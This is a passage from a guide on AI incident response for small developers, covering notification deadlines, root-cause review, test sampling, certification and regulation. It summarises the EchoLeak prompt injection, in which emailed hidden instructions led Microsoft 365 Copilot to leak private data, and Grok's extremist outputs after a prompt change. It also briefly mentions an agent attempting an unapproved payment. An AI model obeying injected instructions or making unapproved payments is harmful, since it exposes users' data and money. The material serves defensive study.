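| Friday, 6 p.m. | A researcher reports the flaw to the security address | The contract's 24 hours start |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The logs show that a stranger has already used it | GDPR's 72 hours start, as do the Cyber Resilience Act's 24 and 72 hours |
| Friday, 8:30 p.m. | The incident lead decides that the leak is reportable | |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | An engineer repairs the server | The act's 14 days for a final report start |
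| Saturday, 10 a.m. | The lead sends the first report to all three recipients | |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | | The contract deadline passes |
| Saturday, 8 p.m. | | The act's deadline for a warning passes |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | | GDPR's deadline and the act's deadline for a fuller notice pass |

The contract's clock started two hours before the others because it runs from suspicion. Under GDPR, regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. Here, that was when the engineer saw the downloads. Detection took 71 hours, the decision half an hour and the notice 13.5 hours. The company met every deadline with at least eight hours to spare.

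If nobody had checked the security address until 9 a.m. on Monday, the company would already have missed its contract's notification deadline by 39 hours. It could also have had to explain to the regulator why a clear warning went unread for a weekend.

One short report can serve all three recipients, because each of them accepts an incomplete first notice or asks for less than the company already knows:

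> At 8 p.m. on Friday we found that someone had read other users' conversations by changing a number in requests to our server. The first such request was on Tuesday at 9 p.m. So far we have counted about 1,900 conversations from 620 people, and some discuss health. We repaired the server at 9 p.m. on Friday. We do not yet know who did this or whether they kept copies. We will send an update by noon on Monday. Our incident lead is available by phone at any hour.

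The lead then adds a few lines for each recipient. The hotel chain needs to know how many of its staff are among the 620. The data protection authority needs the likely consequences for those people and the steps the company has taken to protect them. Reports on the Cyber Resilience Act's platform include the countries where the app is available, and the 72-hour notice covers the product, the nature of the flaw and anything users can do about it. None of the recipients needs the conversations themselves, and sending those would spread the leak.

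By Monday noon, the incident lead can correct the numbers and send the update to authorities, partners and affected people. A regulator will usually forgive an estimate of people affected that rises from 620 to 710, but a confident statement that nobody's health data leaked is much harder to withdraw.

The company also needs to tell the 620 people without undue delay, because strangers may have read about their medication or drinking. Their message should be shorter and should state which conversations leaked, warn them about anyone who contacts them quoting the contents, and give them a way to reach a person. If some live in California and state law covers the data, the company has 30 days from discovery to notify them, but it has no reason to make them wait longer than everyone else.

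Writing the report might take an hour and adapting it another two. If the lead also had to find the right regulator, register for the reporting platform and reread the contract on Saturday morning, the work could take all day. The company can do those tasks in advance and have a template ready for the first report.

### Whether a candid report creates liability

A founder's lawyer may object to sending any of this. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report explains what failed, when the company discovered it, what the engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. A firm with 14 staff could run out of money defending a lawsuit it would eventually have won.

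Voluntary disclosure can also lead to more questions. After Anthropic published its security incidents in July 2026, a member of Congress wrote to ask for the logs. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a follow-up letter and pressed the company again. A company that had published nothing would not have received a letter. Large developers have policy staff to handle such questions, while at the sleep company the incident lead would have to do it.

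However, not disclosing an incident is also legally risky, and the penalty can be worse. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber, then seven years old, paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty and did not tell the people affected until the following year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. A company that fails to report a personal data breach in the EU can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

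Withholding a report also protects a company less than founders tend to think. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand the logs, chat messages and emails that the report would have used. Sending everything through a lawyer does not reliably prevent this. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

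Some laws give limited protection to companies that report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. Under FDA rules, a device report is not an admission that the product caused the harm, and German law restricts the use of a breach notice in proceedings to fine the company that sent it. These rules do not prevent an injured person from suing over the underlying harm, and they may not keep the facts in the report out of court.

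A small firm can reduce the remaining risk by wording its first report carefully. The report should give times, numbers, actions and unknowns, and leave out blame. For example, an engineer can write "The server did not check who was asking", which the firm can confirm from its logs, but should not write "We were careless", which is a legal conclusion that someone working late at night could get wrong. The lead should also phone the insurer early, because many policies require prompt notice and forbid the company to admit liability without the insurer's consent.

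The lawyer's objection is stronger for near misses, which most AI developers have no duty to report. If the invoice agent's attempted payment failed, the developer gains little from telling the government and creates a document that a future plaintiff could use to show it knew of the danger. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend less burdensome ways to report and strong standards on conflicts of interest. Hoefer mentions similar proposals from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, for encouraging early and candid reports. Until developers have more protection when they report, a small developer can still share the pattern without the details. For example, it could report that an agent attempted an unapproved payment and that a transfer limit stopped it, without naming the customer.

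## Finding the cause and preventing a repeat

By Sunday morning, the sleep company has restored Wednesday's version and the assistant no longer recommends a double dose of sleeping tablets. But nobody yet knows why Thursday's update produced that answer. If the team releases the same improvements next week without finding out, the assistant may recommend the wrong dose again.

### Two ways to learn from an incident

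Software teams usually hold a post-incident review, which is a meeting followed by a short document. The people who handled the incident reconstruct a timeline from logs and messages, discuss what contributed to the fault, and agree on fixes. They try to avoid blame, because engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that explain the mistake. The sleep company would therefore ask what made it easy to publish a leaflet with the wrong dose, rather than who published it.

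Medical device makers use corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which distinguishes kinds of fix. *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, an FDA training talk by Tartal, gives the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Changing the word is a correction. Finding out why nobody noticed the mistake, and adding a spell-check, is corrective action. Adding a spell-check because another team had trouble with misspellings is preventive action.

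At the sleep company, restoring Wednesday's version was only containment. Deleting the leaflet is a correction, and having a pharmacist approve every document that contains a dose is corrective action. *QMSR Inspections*, a guide by the consultancy The FDA Group to the US medical device rules that took effect in February 2026, advises firms to label containment and corrective action separately in their records. Without separate labels, a rollback can be mistaken for a finished repair.

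| Step | Software post-incident review | Medical-device CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually an incident that staff noticed | Incidents, complaints, audits, repairs and trends in the data |
| Cause | The team discusses contributing causes | The firm investigates and documents the cause |
| Fix | A list of tasks with owners | A correction, a corrective action or both, in proportion to the risk |
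| Check | Often only that someone finished the task | Evidence that the fix works and causes no new problem |
| Same fault elsewhere | Optional | The firm looks across related products |

The review might take six hours of the sleep company's staff time, with three people in a one-hour meeting and one of them writing for three more hours. The full device procedure could add about 22 hours for experiments, tests, a search for similar faults, a later check and paperwork. The total of about 28 hours would be more than a tenth of the six engineers' combined working week. The company could reserve the full procedure for incidents at severity levels 1 and 2. Tartal also tells manufacturers to set a threshold for CAPA, because not every fault needs it.

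The review's main weakness is that nobody has to check whether the fixes were made or whether they worked. Reviewers can also miss the same fault elsewhere. Lovable's 2026 leak continued partly because the company had protected new projects but not existing ones. Avoiding blame is also hard in a firm of 14, since everyone knows who made the change, and the founder who approved it may be running the meeting.

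CAPA has the opposite weakness, because a firm can complete every form and still have the problem. *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* (The FDA Group, 2026) describes a large device maker that took three quarters to act after its own data showed that a corrective action was failing. Tartal warns about firms that repeatedly name retraining as the corrective action while the problem continues, which suggests they never found the cause. CAPA also suits products that change slowly. The sleep assistant might have four updates in 30 days, so a check at the end of the month would test a different product from the one the team repaired.

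### Why AI faults are hard to explain

Because a model's answers vary, an engineer who changes one thing has to compare how often the wrong answer appears before and after the change. If a model gives the wrong dose in 85% of attempts with one version of the instructions and 15% with another, 20 attempts with each will almost certainly show a difference. Telling 15% from 10% would take about 700 attempts with each version.

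The fault may also lie in a model that the developer didn't train. The medicine company can't inspect its rented model, but it can try the same instructions and documents on another provider's model. If both models give the wrong dose, the cause is more likely to be the company's instructions or documents. If only the rented model does, the company still can't be sure, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. It then has to ask the rented model's provider to investigate.

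Logs may lack the information needed to explain an answer. The sleep company's logs don't record which documents the assistant retrieved, so the engineer can see the wrong dose but not the leaflet it came from. Finding the cause is harder with agents. Sidhu and colleagues note that agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace what happened, and that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context users provide.

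Things can go wrong at many points in a system's life, including data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident, according to *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. For example, a filter rushed out after an incident to block every mention of tablets could also block the advice to call a doctor after an overdose.

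### Sorting the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three kinds of causal factor for organising an incident investigation and lists the records that help to test each one.

| Factor | What it covers | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools and filters | Change records, filter logs |
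| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | Users' messages, retrieved documents, tool errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions, which also help with the other two |

The third label describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The agent's written reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer.

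The factors work together, and each suggests a different fix. Ezell and colleagues apply them to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor. The surrounding software's failure to filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving was a system factor.

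It is less clear why Copilot followed the attacker's commands. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't contain enough detail to tell which explanation is right. Outsiders would need Copilot's logs and reasoning, and a record of what Microsoft changed, to judge whether the fix dealt with the cause. A start-up that builds on another company's agent would have the same difficulty.

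A small firm should add a fourth heading for its own decisions. The three factors describe the agent and its surroundings, so a team could fill in all of them without asking who approved the release. Aviation investigators use a scheme that also covers supervision and the organisation. Sidhu and colleagues also list approval and escalation records among the evidence worth keeping.

### A one-page review of the faulty update

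Thursday's update to the sleep assistant changed the weights, the instructions and a leaflet. Each could be old or new, which gives eight combinations. An engineer asks a test copy about the tablet 20 times with each combination, or 160 times in all.

The assistant gives the wrong dose in 34 of 40 attempts with the new leaflet and new instructions, in 6 of 40 with the new leaflet and old instructions, and in none of 80 without the new leaflet. The weights, which the engineer suspected first, make no clear difference. The wrong number came from the leaflet, and the new instructions, which told the assistant to prefer the most recent document, made the error much more common.

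The logs show that 15 users received the wrong dose before the engineer switched off answers about medicines on Saturday night. In those 58 hours the assistant had about 290,000 conversations, so the fault affected roughly one in 20,000. The review fits on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Thursday, 10 a.m.: the update goes live. Saturday, 8 p.m.: a user reports the dose. 8:20 p.m.: an engineer switches off answers about medicines. 9:30 p.m.: old weights on a test copy do not remove the fault. 11 p.m.: the engineer restores all five parts of Wednesday's release. |
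| Contributing causes | Contextual: the leaflet gave twice the correct dose. System: the instructions favoured new documents, and no filter checked doses. Cognitive: the assistant had the correct dose in an older leaflet but did not mention the conflict. Company: nobody with medical training read the new leaflet. |
| Corrective action | A pharmacist approves every document that contains a dose. The head of product arranges this before the next release. |
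| New regression test | Before every release, the assistant answers 60 varied questions about this tablet. One wrong dose blocks the release. The engineer who manages releases builds the test by Friday. |
| Same fault elsewhere | The pharmacist checks the other 40 leaflets within two weeks. The incident lead is responsible. |
| Better evidence | The logs record which documents the assistant retrieves. The engineer on duty adds this by Friday. |
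| Check after 30 days | The deputy lead searches the logs for wrong doses and confirms that the test ran before each release. |

A regression test recreates the conditions of an earlier failure to check that it hasn't returned. The deputy does the final check because people who designed a fix tend to look for signs that it worked. The check can't be delayed by a week because the company deletes conversation text after 30 days.

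### How many clean tests a fix needs

Suppose the engineer had never found the leaflet and could not reproduce the fault on demand. The team would then retrain the model and run ordinary test conversations to see whether that had fixed it. As in a staged release, the tests could all be clean by luck. If the fault still affected one conversation in 20,000, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row would be (19,999/20,000)^*n*.

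The team wants no more than a 5% chance of missing a fault that occurs in at least one in 20,000 conversations, which requires testing 59,914 conversations, or about 60,000. If the fault appears in none of them, the team can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 20,000.

| Clean test conversations | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean result if the fault remains at 1 in 20,000 |
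|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 92,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1% |

An engineer who closes the case after trying 20 conversations and seeing nothing wrong has learned almost nothing about a fault this rare. Even 20,000 clean conversations would be weak evidence, because a product with the original fault would pass that test more than a third of the time.

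The calculation assumes that every wrong answer is noticed. If a second model checks the conversations and catches only half the wrong doses, the team needs 120,000 conversations. If that model also wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, a person has to read about 120 flags, which takes four hours at two minutes each.

The team needs far fewer test questions once it knows the cause. In the experiment, the assistant gave the wrong dose in 85% of conversations about this tablet, so about one in 17,000 of all conversations must be about it. If the assistant gives the right dose in answer to all 60 questions about the tablet, the team can be 95% confident that the fault now affects fewer than 5% of conversations about it, or fewer than one in 340,000 of all conversations. Sixty targeted questions therefore give stronger evidence about this fault than 60,000 random ones, though they don't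 test the assistant on other tablets.

Live use is the largest test of a fix. The sleep assistant has 3.6 million conversations in 30 days, and at the original rate about 180 of them would contain the wrong dose. The deputy's search should find some of these even if it misses most. A company with 400 equally active users would have only 1,200 conversations a day and need 50 days to reach 60,000. Finding the cause matters more for a company that small, because it can't rely on heavy use to show that a fix has worked.

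### How often device makers fall short

Many medical device makers do this work badly, even though the law requires it and inspectors check it. *FDA Warning Letters, Consequences and Costs to the US Medical Device Industry* (Anderson and Tan, 2023) reports that about half the device firms FDA inspected from 2013 to 2019 had at least one problem with corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

The problem has continued. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade site's analysis of FDA's data, counts 2,660 citations of device firms in fiscal year 2025. Inadequate CAPA procedures were the most common reason, with 279 citations (10.5%), followed by poor complaint handling, with 211 (7.9%). Another 63 concerned CAPA records. FDA's *Inspection Observations* says its yearly spreadsheets aren't a complete list, partly because inspectors prepare some citations by hand. The figures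 also count citations rather than firms, so they don't show what share of firms failed.

More serious cases lead to warning letters. In the same fiscal year, 26 letters to device makers cited CAPA and 23 cited complaint files, according to *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices in the Past Fiscal Year*.

At a conference in May 2026, an FDA official described the first hundred or so inspections under the new rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). Risk management was the most common problem, complaint handling came third, and corrective action was lower on the list. The lower ranking doesn't necessarily mean that corrective action had become less of a problem. FDA's inspection manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), covers corrective action, preventive action and data analysis as separate subjects, and the FDA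 Group points out that splitting the old corrective and preventive action (CAPA) category makes each part look smaller. About four months after the rules took effect, the same official listed corrective action second.

*The QMSR is Here* (Mullen and Petrikovsky, 2026) reports that risk management accounted for more than 20% of FDA citations by August. Some of these citations concern a failure to learn from incidents. The first warning letter that FDA published under the new rules, to Linemaster Switch Corporation, criticised a procedure that did not define how complaints, injuries and recalls should feed into the company's risk assessment. The second, to Koven Technologies, cited missing documented procedures for controlling design changes and judging their effect on safety. An AI developer has the same gap if it updates its product every week without documented procedures for controlling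 those changes and judging their effect on safety.

Inspectors cite medical device companies for missing or inadequate procedures much more often than for poor investigations. *Analysis of FDA warning letters issued to US medical device companies* (Anderson and Tan, 2023) classified 407 violations of corrective and preventive action (CAPA) requirements in 355 letters from 2013 to 2019. Failure to establish and maintain procedures made up 72%, failure to check the fix 4.4%, and failure to investigate the cause 2%. The last two figures may understate how often firms fail at those steps, because inspectors at the time began with a firm's procedures and most letters cited only one CAPA violation. An inspector who found no usable procedure may have had little reason to cite the later steps.

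None of these counts separates small firms from large ones, so saying that small manufacturers do worse would be a guess. More than 80% of US device companies have fewer than 50 employees, but the inspected firms may not be typical because FDA prioritizes high-risk products when it chooses whom to inspect.

Some of the inspectors' examples are still easy to imagine at a small firm. In *MedCon* (Craven, 2026), a report from an industry conference, one FDA inspector describes companies that copy the regulation, sign it and call it their procedure, though it doesn't tell staff what to do. Another found a single worker who had to check every unit throughout a 12-hour shift. The sleep company would make the same mistake if it promised that one pharmacist would read every answer about medicines. Reading 2,400 such conversations a day, at one minute each, would take 40 hours.

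### Three failures at xAI

xAI, founded in 2023, had three public failures in six months after changes to its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues use this as an example of a system factor, because a change to Grok's standing instructions caused it. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

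Late on 7 July, xAI released an update to Grok, which then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The update was active for 16 hours. In an explanation published on 12 July, xAI traced the fault to code that supplied Grok's instructions, not to the underlying model. Its engineers had experimented with removing parts of the instructions and found several lines responsible, including an instruction to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok imitated them. xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system.

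In its July review, xAI identified a specific cause, which many companies don't do when they apologise. But it didn't explain why the safeguards it had promised in May failed to prevent the new incident. Those safeguards mainly controlled who could change the chatbot's instructions, and xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. An approved change can be just as harmful if nobody tests how the chatbot responds to hostile posts.

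A check 30 days after the May failure would probably have found nothing wrong, because the July update had not yet gone live. xAI needed a test that ran before every release and included extremist posts.

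## Testing from outside whether a small developer can respond

The sleep company can check its own fixes because it has the logs and a test copy of the product. The hotel chain that buys its app doesn't have these, and neither does an investor, insurer or inspector, who may have only a day or two to judge whether the company could cope with an incident. They can ask for a certificate, which is quick, or watch how the company responds to an incident.

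### What the standards cover

SIM3 and OWASP SAMM are maturity models, which rate how developed a team's security practices are. NIST's framework tiers do something similar for a whole organisation. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a firm's controls, ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI, and AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents.

| Instrument | AI incidents covered | Evidence accepted | Can a firm of 15 complete it? |
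|---|---|---|---|
| SIM3 | None specifically; it covers computer security | Documents, approvals, audit records | Self-assessment yes; certification rarely |
| OWASP SAMM | None specifically; it covers software security | Interviews and the firm's own scores | Yes, except the top level |
| NIST tiers | None specifically; an AI version is in draft | The firm's own judgement | Yes, but nobody certifies the result |
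| SOC 2, Type II | Security incidents only | Records from several months | Yes, at a cost |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Reports of harm from outsiders; telling users about incidents | Documents, records, interviews | Yes, over several months |
| AIUC-1 | Security breaches, harmful outputs, costly hallucinations | Documents, records, outside tests | Yes, if it can pay for tests every quarter |

*SIM3 v2 interim* (Stikvoort, Kossakowski and Maj, 2023) lists 45 parameters, such as what a team may do without asking and how to reach it in an emergency, and rates each from level 0 to 4. At level 2 somebody has written the practice down, at level 3 the head of the team has approved it, and at level 4 senior management has it checked regularly. A firm could therefore reach level 3 with a rollback procedure that doesn't work.

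The model is long, but it suits small teams. It requires only three members, who can be part-time, and a team with few incidents can track them in a shared spreadsheet. The Open CSIRT Foundation's *SIM3 mentoring* (2023) describes an online tool for a quick self-assessment. Certification is much harder. TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, certifies only teams that have been accredited members for at least eight months. The process includes a full-day workshop, can take a year, and costs €3,400 in fees over three years. An outside assessment without certification takes about six weeks, including the report, according to HvS-Consulting's *SIM3 assessment & audit*, which advertises the firm's own service.

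OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes SAMM for free. One of its 15 practices is incident management, which has separate questions on detection and response. The highest level of response calls for a dedicated team, which a firm of 15 people won't have. SAMM also averages the two sets of answers, so a firm that detects every incident but can't respond to any gets a middling score.

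NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", that describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk. A firm can choose its own tier. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the draft AI version. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. None of these includes a chatbot that gives bad advice without an attacker's help. NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, when it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

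A Type I SOC 2 report covers the design of a firm's controls on a single date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over several months. Type II is better evidence because the auditor examines records of what staff did. But if the firm had no security incident in that period, the auditor has no response to examine. Many start-ups buy these reports, often for tens of thousands of dollars, because large customers insist on them.

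ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it includes controls for letting outsiders report harm from an AI system and for telling users about incidents, and it requires firms to correct failures. However, a firm chooses which of its systems the certificate covers and can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The standard also sets no time limit for stopping a faulty model.

AIUC-1 covers AI incidents most directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) supplied the July 2026 text with *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard calls for written failure plans, each with accountable owners, for security breaches, harmful outputs, and hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. It also calls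 for outside experts to test the product at least every three months. Some provisions allow for small firms. An existing employee can lead the response to a breach, and an optional quality system should be in proportion to the firm's size.

The failure plans mention "system freeze capabilities" only as an example of a possible step, and nobody has to demonstrate a freeze in a timed test. AIUC went further in its consultation response, recommending that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works. AIUC has an interest in the standard's success because it writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificates, though accredited outside auditors assess the controls.

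### How a certificate can mislead

An auditor can confirm that the sleep company has an approved failure plan without anyone testing the off switch. Ratings of published safety frameworks have the same weakness. Even a demanding certificate may set its strictest requirements for the wrong documents. Trusted Introducer (2010), the scheme behind TF-CSIRT's certificates, requires level 3 for contacting the press office but only level 2 for resolving incidents. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies security controls, relies on better evidence, including records of past AI incidents and practice exercises that cover AI threats. Its examples are attacks, such as poisoned training data, so it would probably miss a wrong dose in a leaflet.

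A certificate can also cover the wrong system. The cloud host's report covers its servers and the upstream provider's certificate covers its model, but neither covers the instructions and filters that a small developer added. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that AI features and third-party dependencies are in scope. A certificate can go out of date quickly too. AIUC lists changes to the model, its instructions or its retrieval sources as reasons to reassess a product. The sleep company's Thursday update changed all three, so a certificate issued on Wednesday would have described the assistant as it was before those changes.

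The audit itself may be weak. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, faked the work behind its customers' certificates by producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that merely approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The business magazine Inc. reported the allegations and Delve's reply, in which the company disputed them and said that its customers' reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates.

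Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since two start-ups that use the same cloud host and software will have many identical controls. Identical test results would be harder to explain. Inc. reported that several customers, including Lovable, announced moves to other platforms while the dispute was unresolved, but its account does not connect Delve to Lovable's security flaws.

If the allegations are true, customers may bear much of the cost. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) used the case to argue that a report can differ from what a supplier actually does. Chio runs Coverbase, another company in this market, but the point holds even for an honest audit.

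An assessor can do a useful review of a certificate in half an hour. The auditor's report should name the product and dates it covers, list the suppliers it leaves out, and describe any failures the auditor found. The assessor should also check that the auditor is licensed and ask who chose the records to examine. The assessor can read the firm's response plan in another half hour. Brennen lists nine topics for such a plan, including how staff reproduce a reported fault, how they preserve evidence, and when they should watch a problem instead of stopping it immediately.

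### Four direct tests

The easiest test is to send a harmless report to the firm's published address. Late on a Saturday, the assessor writes that the firm's assistant told someone to stop taking epilepsy medicine. At the end of the message, the assessor explains that it is a test, so nobody switches off the live product, and asks the reader to reply with the severity level they would have chosen and their first step. The assessor learns how long the message waited and whether the reader understood the danger. Trusted Introducer provides a precedent, as it regularly tests the contact details and security addresses of the teams it certifies.

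One quick reply is weak evidence that a developer responds reliably. A firm that misses one message in five has an 80% chance of answering a single test message, a 51% chance of answering all of three and a 33% chance of answering all of five. The assessor should therefore send several messages over two weeks, using the support desk and the in-app form as well as the security address.

A timed rollback shows whether the firm can restore an old version. The assessor picks one of the last five releases, and an engineer who did not build the release system restores it on a test copy. The assessor records when the faulty version stops answering and when the old one passes a set of 20 questions. At the sleep company, a rollback that took six hours instead of half an hour would let users start another 27,500 conversations with the faulty version. The test also exposes missing files and permissions.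 A live rollback may take longer than the test, because moving real users can be slower. A firm that rents its model can test switching to its fallback instead.

Closed complaints show how staff acted when no one was assessing them. The assessor picks ten closed harm reports at random and checks when each arrived, who judged it, and why the firm closed it. The assessor then reads 60 ordinary support tickets to look for harm reports that staff missed. If 5% of such tickets describe harm, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading 60 tickets takes about two hours. The assessor should sample from the full run of ticket numbers so that the firm can't leave out awkward cases. A new firm may have no complaints to sample, in which case the assessor has to rely on the test messages.

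During the tabletop exercise, the incident lead should be unreachable, and the deputy should not know the scenario in advance. Twenty minutes in, the assessor might announce that a journalist has called and that the cloud host's emergency line is busy. If the deputy keeps saying that the lead would know, the plan depends on one person. Stikvoort and colleagues suggest asking several team members to explain the same unwritten practice, which is a quicker check. Their answers will probably differ. Neither method shows whether the tools work, because people only talk and don't use them.

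The document reading, rollback, complaints and exercise take about eight hours altogether, so they fit into two days with time for questions. An assessor with only half a day should choose the rollback and the complaints, because they give evidence of what the firm can do and has done.

### Consent and fairness

The firm should agree to the tests in writing. An assessor who sends a false injury report without permission could make the sleep company withdraw a product that people are using, and one who probes its servers may break the law. The agreement can set a two-week window for test messages without giving the exact time. It should also keep the tests away from live users and limit the staff time they take.

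Consent to a test means less when a start-up depends on the customer who asks for it. The start-up should at least know beforehand who will see the results and how they may use them. If an insurer could later cite a failed exercise to refuse a claim, a sensible founder would decline to take part, and the insurer would learn nothing about how the start-up handles incidents.

A fair assessor holds the firm to its own published response times, as long as those times are appropriate to the danger. Google's five-minute response would be unreasonable to expect from a team of six engineers, but a promise to reply within a week would be too slow for a product that discusses medicines. The report should not name the engineer who made a mistake, and the firm should be able to correct errors and retake a failed test.

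The tests might take 12 hours of the firm's staff time. If 20 customers each ran their own, the firm would spend 240 hours, as much as all six engineers work in a week. Customers could instead accept one another's recent results if the product has not changed much since.

### When the lowest score matters more than the mean

Suppose the hotel chain had tested the sleep company a year before the faulty leaflet, when engineers still overwrote each release with the next. The chain scores five tasks from 0 to 3:

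- 0: the firm cannot do the task.
- 1: one person can do it from memory.
- 2: others can do it from written instructions, but with gaps.
- 3: someone other than the usual person did it on time in a test.

| Task | What the tests found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | All five test messages got a reply within 25 minutes | 3 |
| Triage | Staff judged marked harm reports well, but closed two ordinary tickets that mentioned injuries | 2 |
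| Rollback | No earlier release existed, and only an absent founder could switch the assistant off | 0 |
| Notification | The deputy wrote a clear notice but overlooked the hotel contract's 24-hour limit | 2 |
| Review | Past reviews named causes and fixes, but nobody had checked the fixes later | 2 |

The company cannot stop a faulty model, yet its mean score is a respectable 1.8 out of 3 (9 ÷ 5). If an update hurt six people a day and the founder was away for two days, 12 people would be hurt even though the company had read the first report within 25 minutes. Raising triage, notification and review to 3 would lift the mean to 2.4 without reducing the number of people hurt.

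The lowest score matters more than the mean when the tasks depend on one another and the harm continues until someone stops it. A developer needs both an off switch and someone reading the reports, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. Notifying users is also essential when they keep following the product's advice after the conversation ends, as with a sleep plan that lasts for weeks. A weak review is less urgent because it mainly affects the next incident. The mean is useful for tracking one firm's progress, or for choosing between two suppliers that can both stop harm.

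Existing schemes set minimums. Trusted Introducer sets a separate minimum for each parameter, from 1 for classifying incidents to 4 for auditing the team, so a high level on one cannot offset a low level on another. The Open CSIRT Foundation distinguishes such minimums from targets for growth, and cites ENISA's maturity levels as the latter.

The value of a minimum requirement depends on what it checks. The University of Pennsylvania's *Minimum Requirements for Third Parties During Assessment* automatically rates a supplier "Unsatisfactory" if it has no current independent audit report, such as a SOC 2 Type II. The sleep company could pass or fail that check whether or not it had a working rollback.

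Some developers will object that a minimum for rollback punishes firms whose products don't need it. They are right that rollback isn't always necessary, so assessors should score the ability to stop harm by any suitable means. For example, an app that plays prewritten relaxation exercises can go offline with little loss to its users. A firm that can close the app within minutes would get a 3, as would the medicine company if it could switch to its pharmacist's answers just as fast.

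Assessors could instead mark rollback as "not applicable". SIM3 allows this for a few parameters and leaves them out of the score. But if the sleep company chose that option for itself, its mean would rise from 1.8 to 2.25 without any change to the product. The assessor should decide and write down the reason.

A publisher of open weights is harder to assess because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The assessor can score what the publisher controls, such as how quickly it can remove the download and warn known users, and state separately that nobody can stop the remaining copies from being used. Marking recall "not applicable" would hide that danger, and scoring it zero would suggest that the publisher was careless.

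## What regulators and partners should require at minimum

A regulator has to write one rule for thousands of developers, most of which it will never visit, whereas a hotel chain can choose which scores to demand from a supplier. The regulator therefore first has to decide which developers the rule covers. It can decide by company size, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), number of users, or the harm a product can do.

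### Whom a rule should cover

The best argument for basing requirements on company size is that the same duty takes up a larger share of a small firm's time. A duty that takes 100 hours a year uses about 1% of the working time of a five-person firm, but only 0.001% at a firm of 5,000. Headcount and revenue are also easy to check. However, exempting small firms would excuse the nine-person medicine company, even though its assistant may have put a patient in hospital.

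A revenue threshold can also exempt a rich developer. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes a draft US bill under which a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained the most powerful models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would close that gap by requiring any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would require annual audits only for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

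Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

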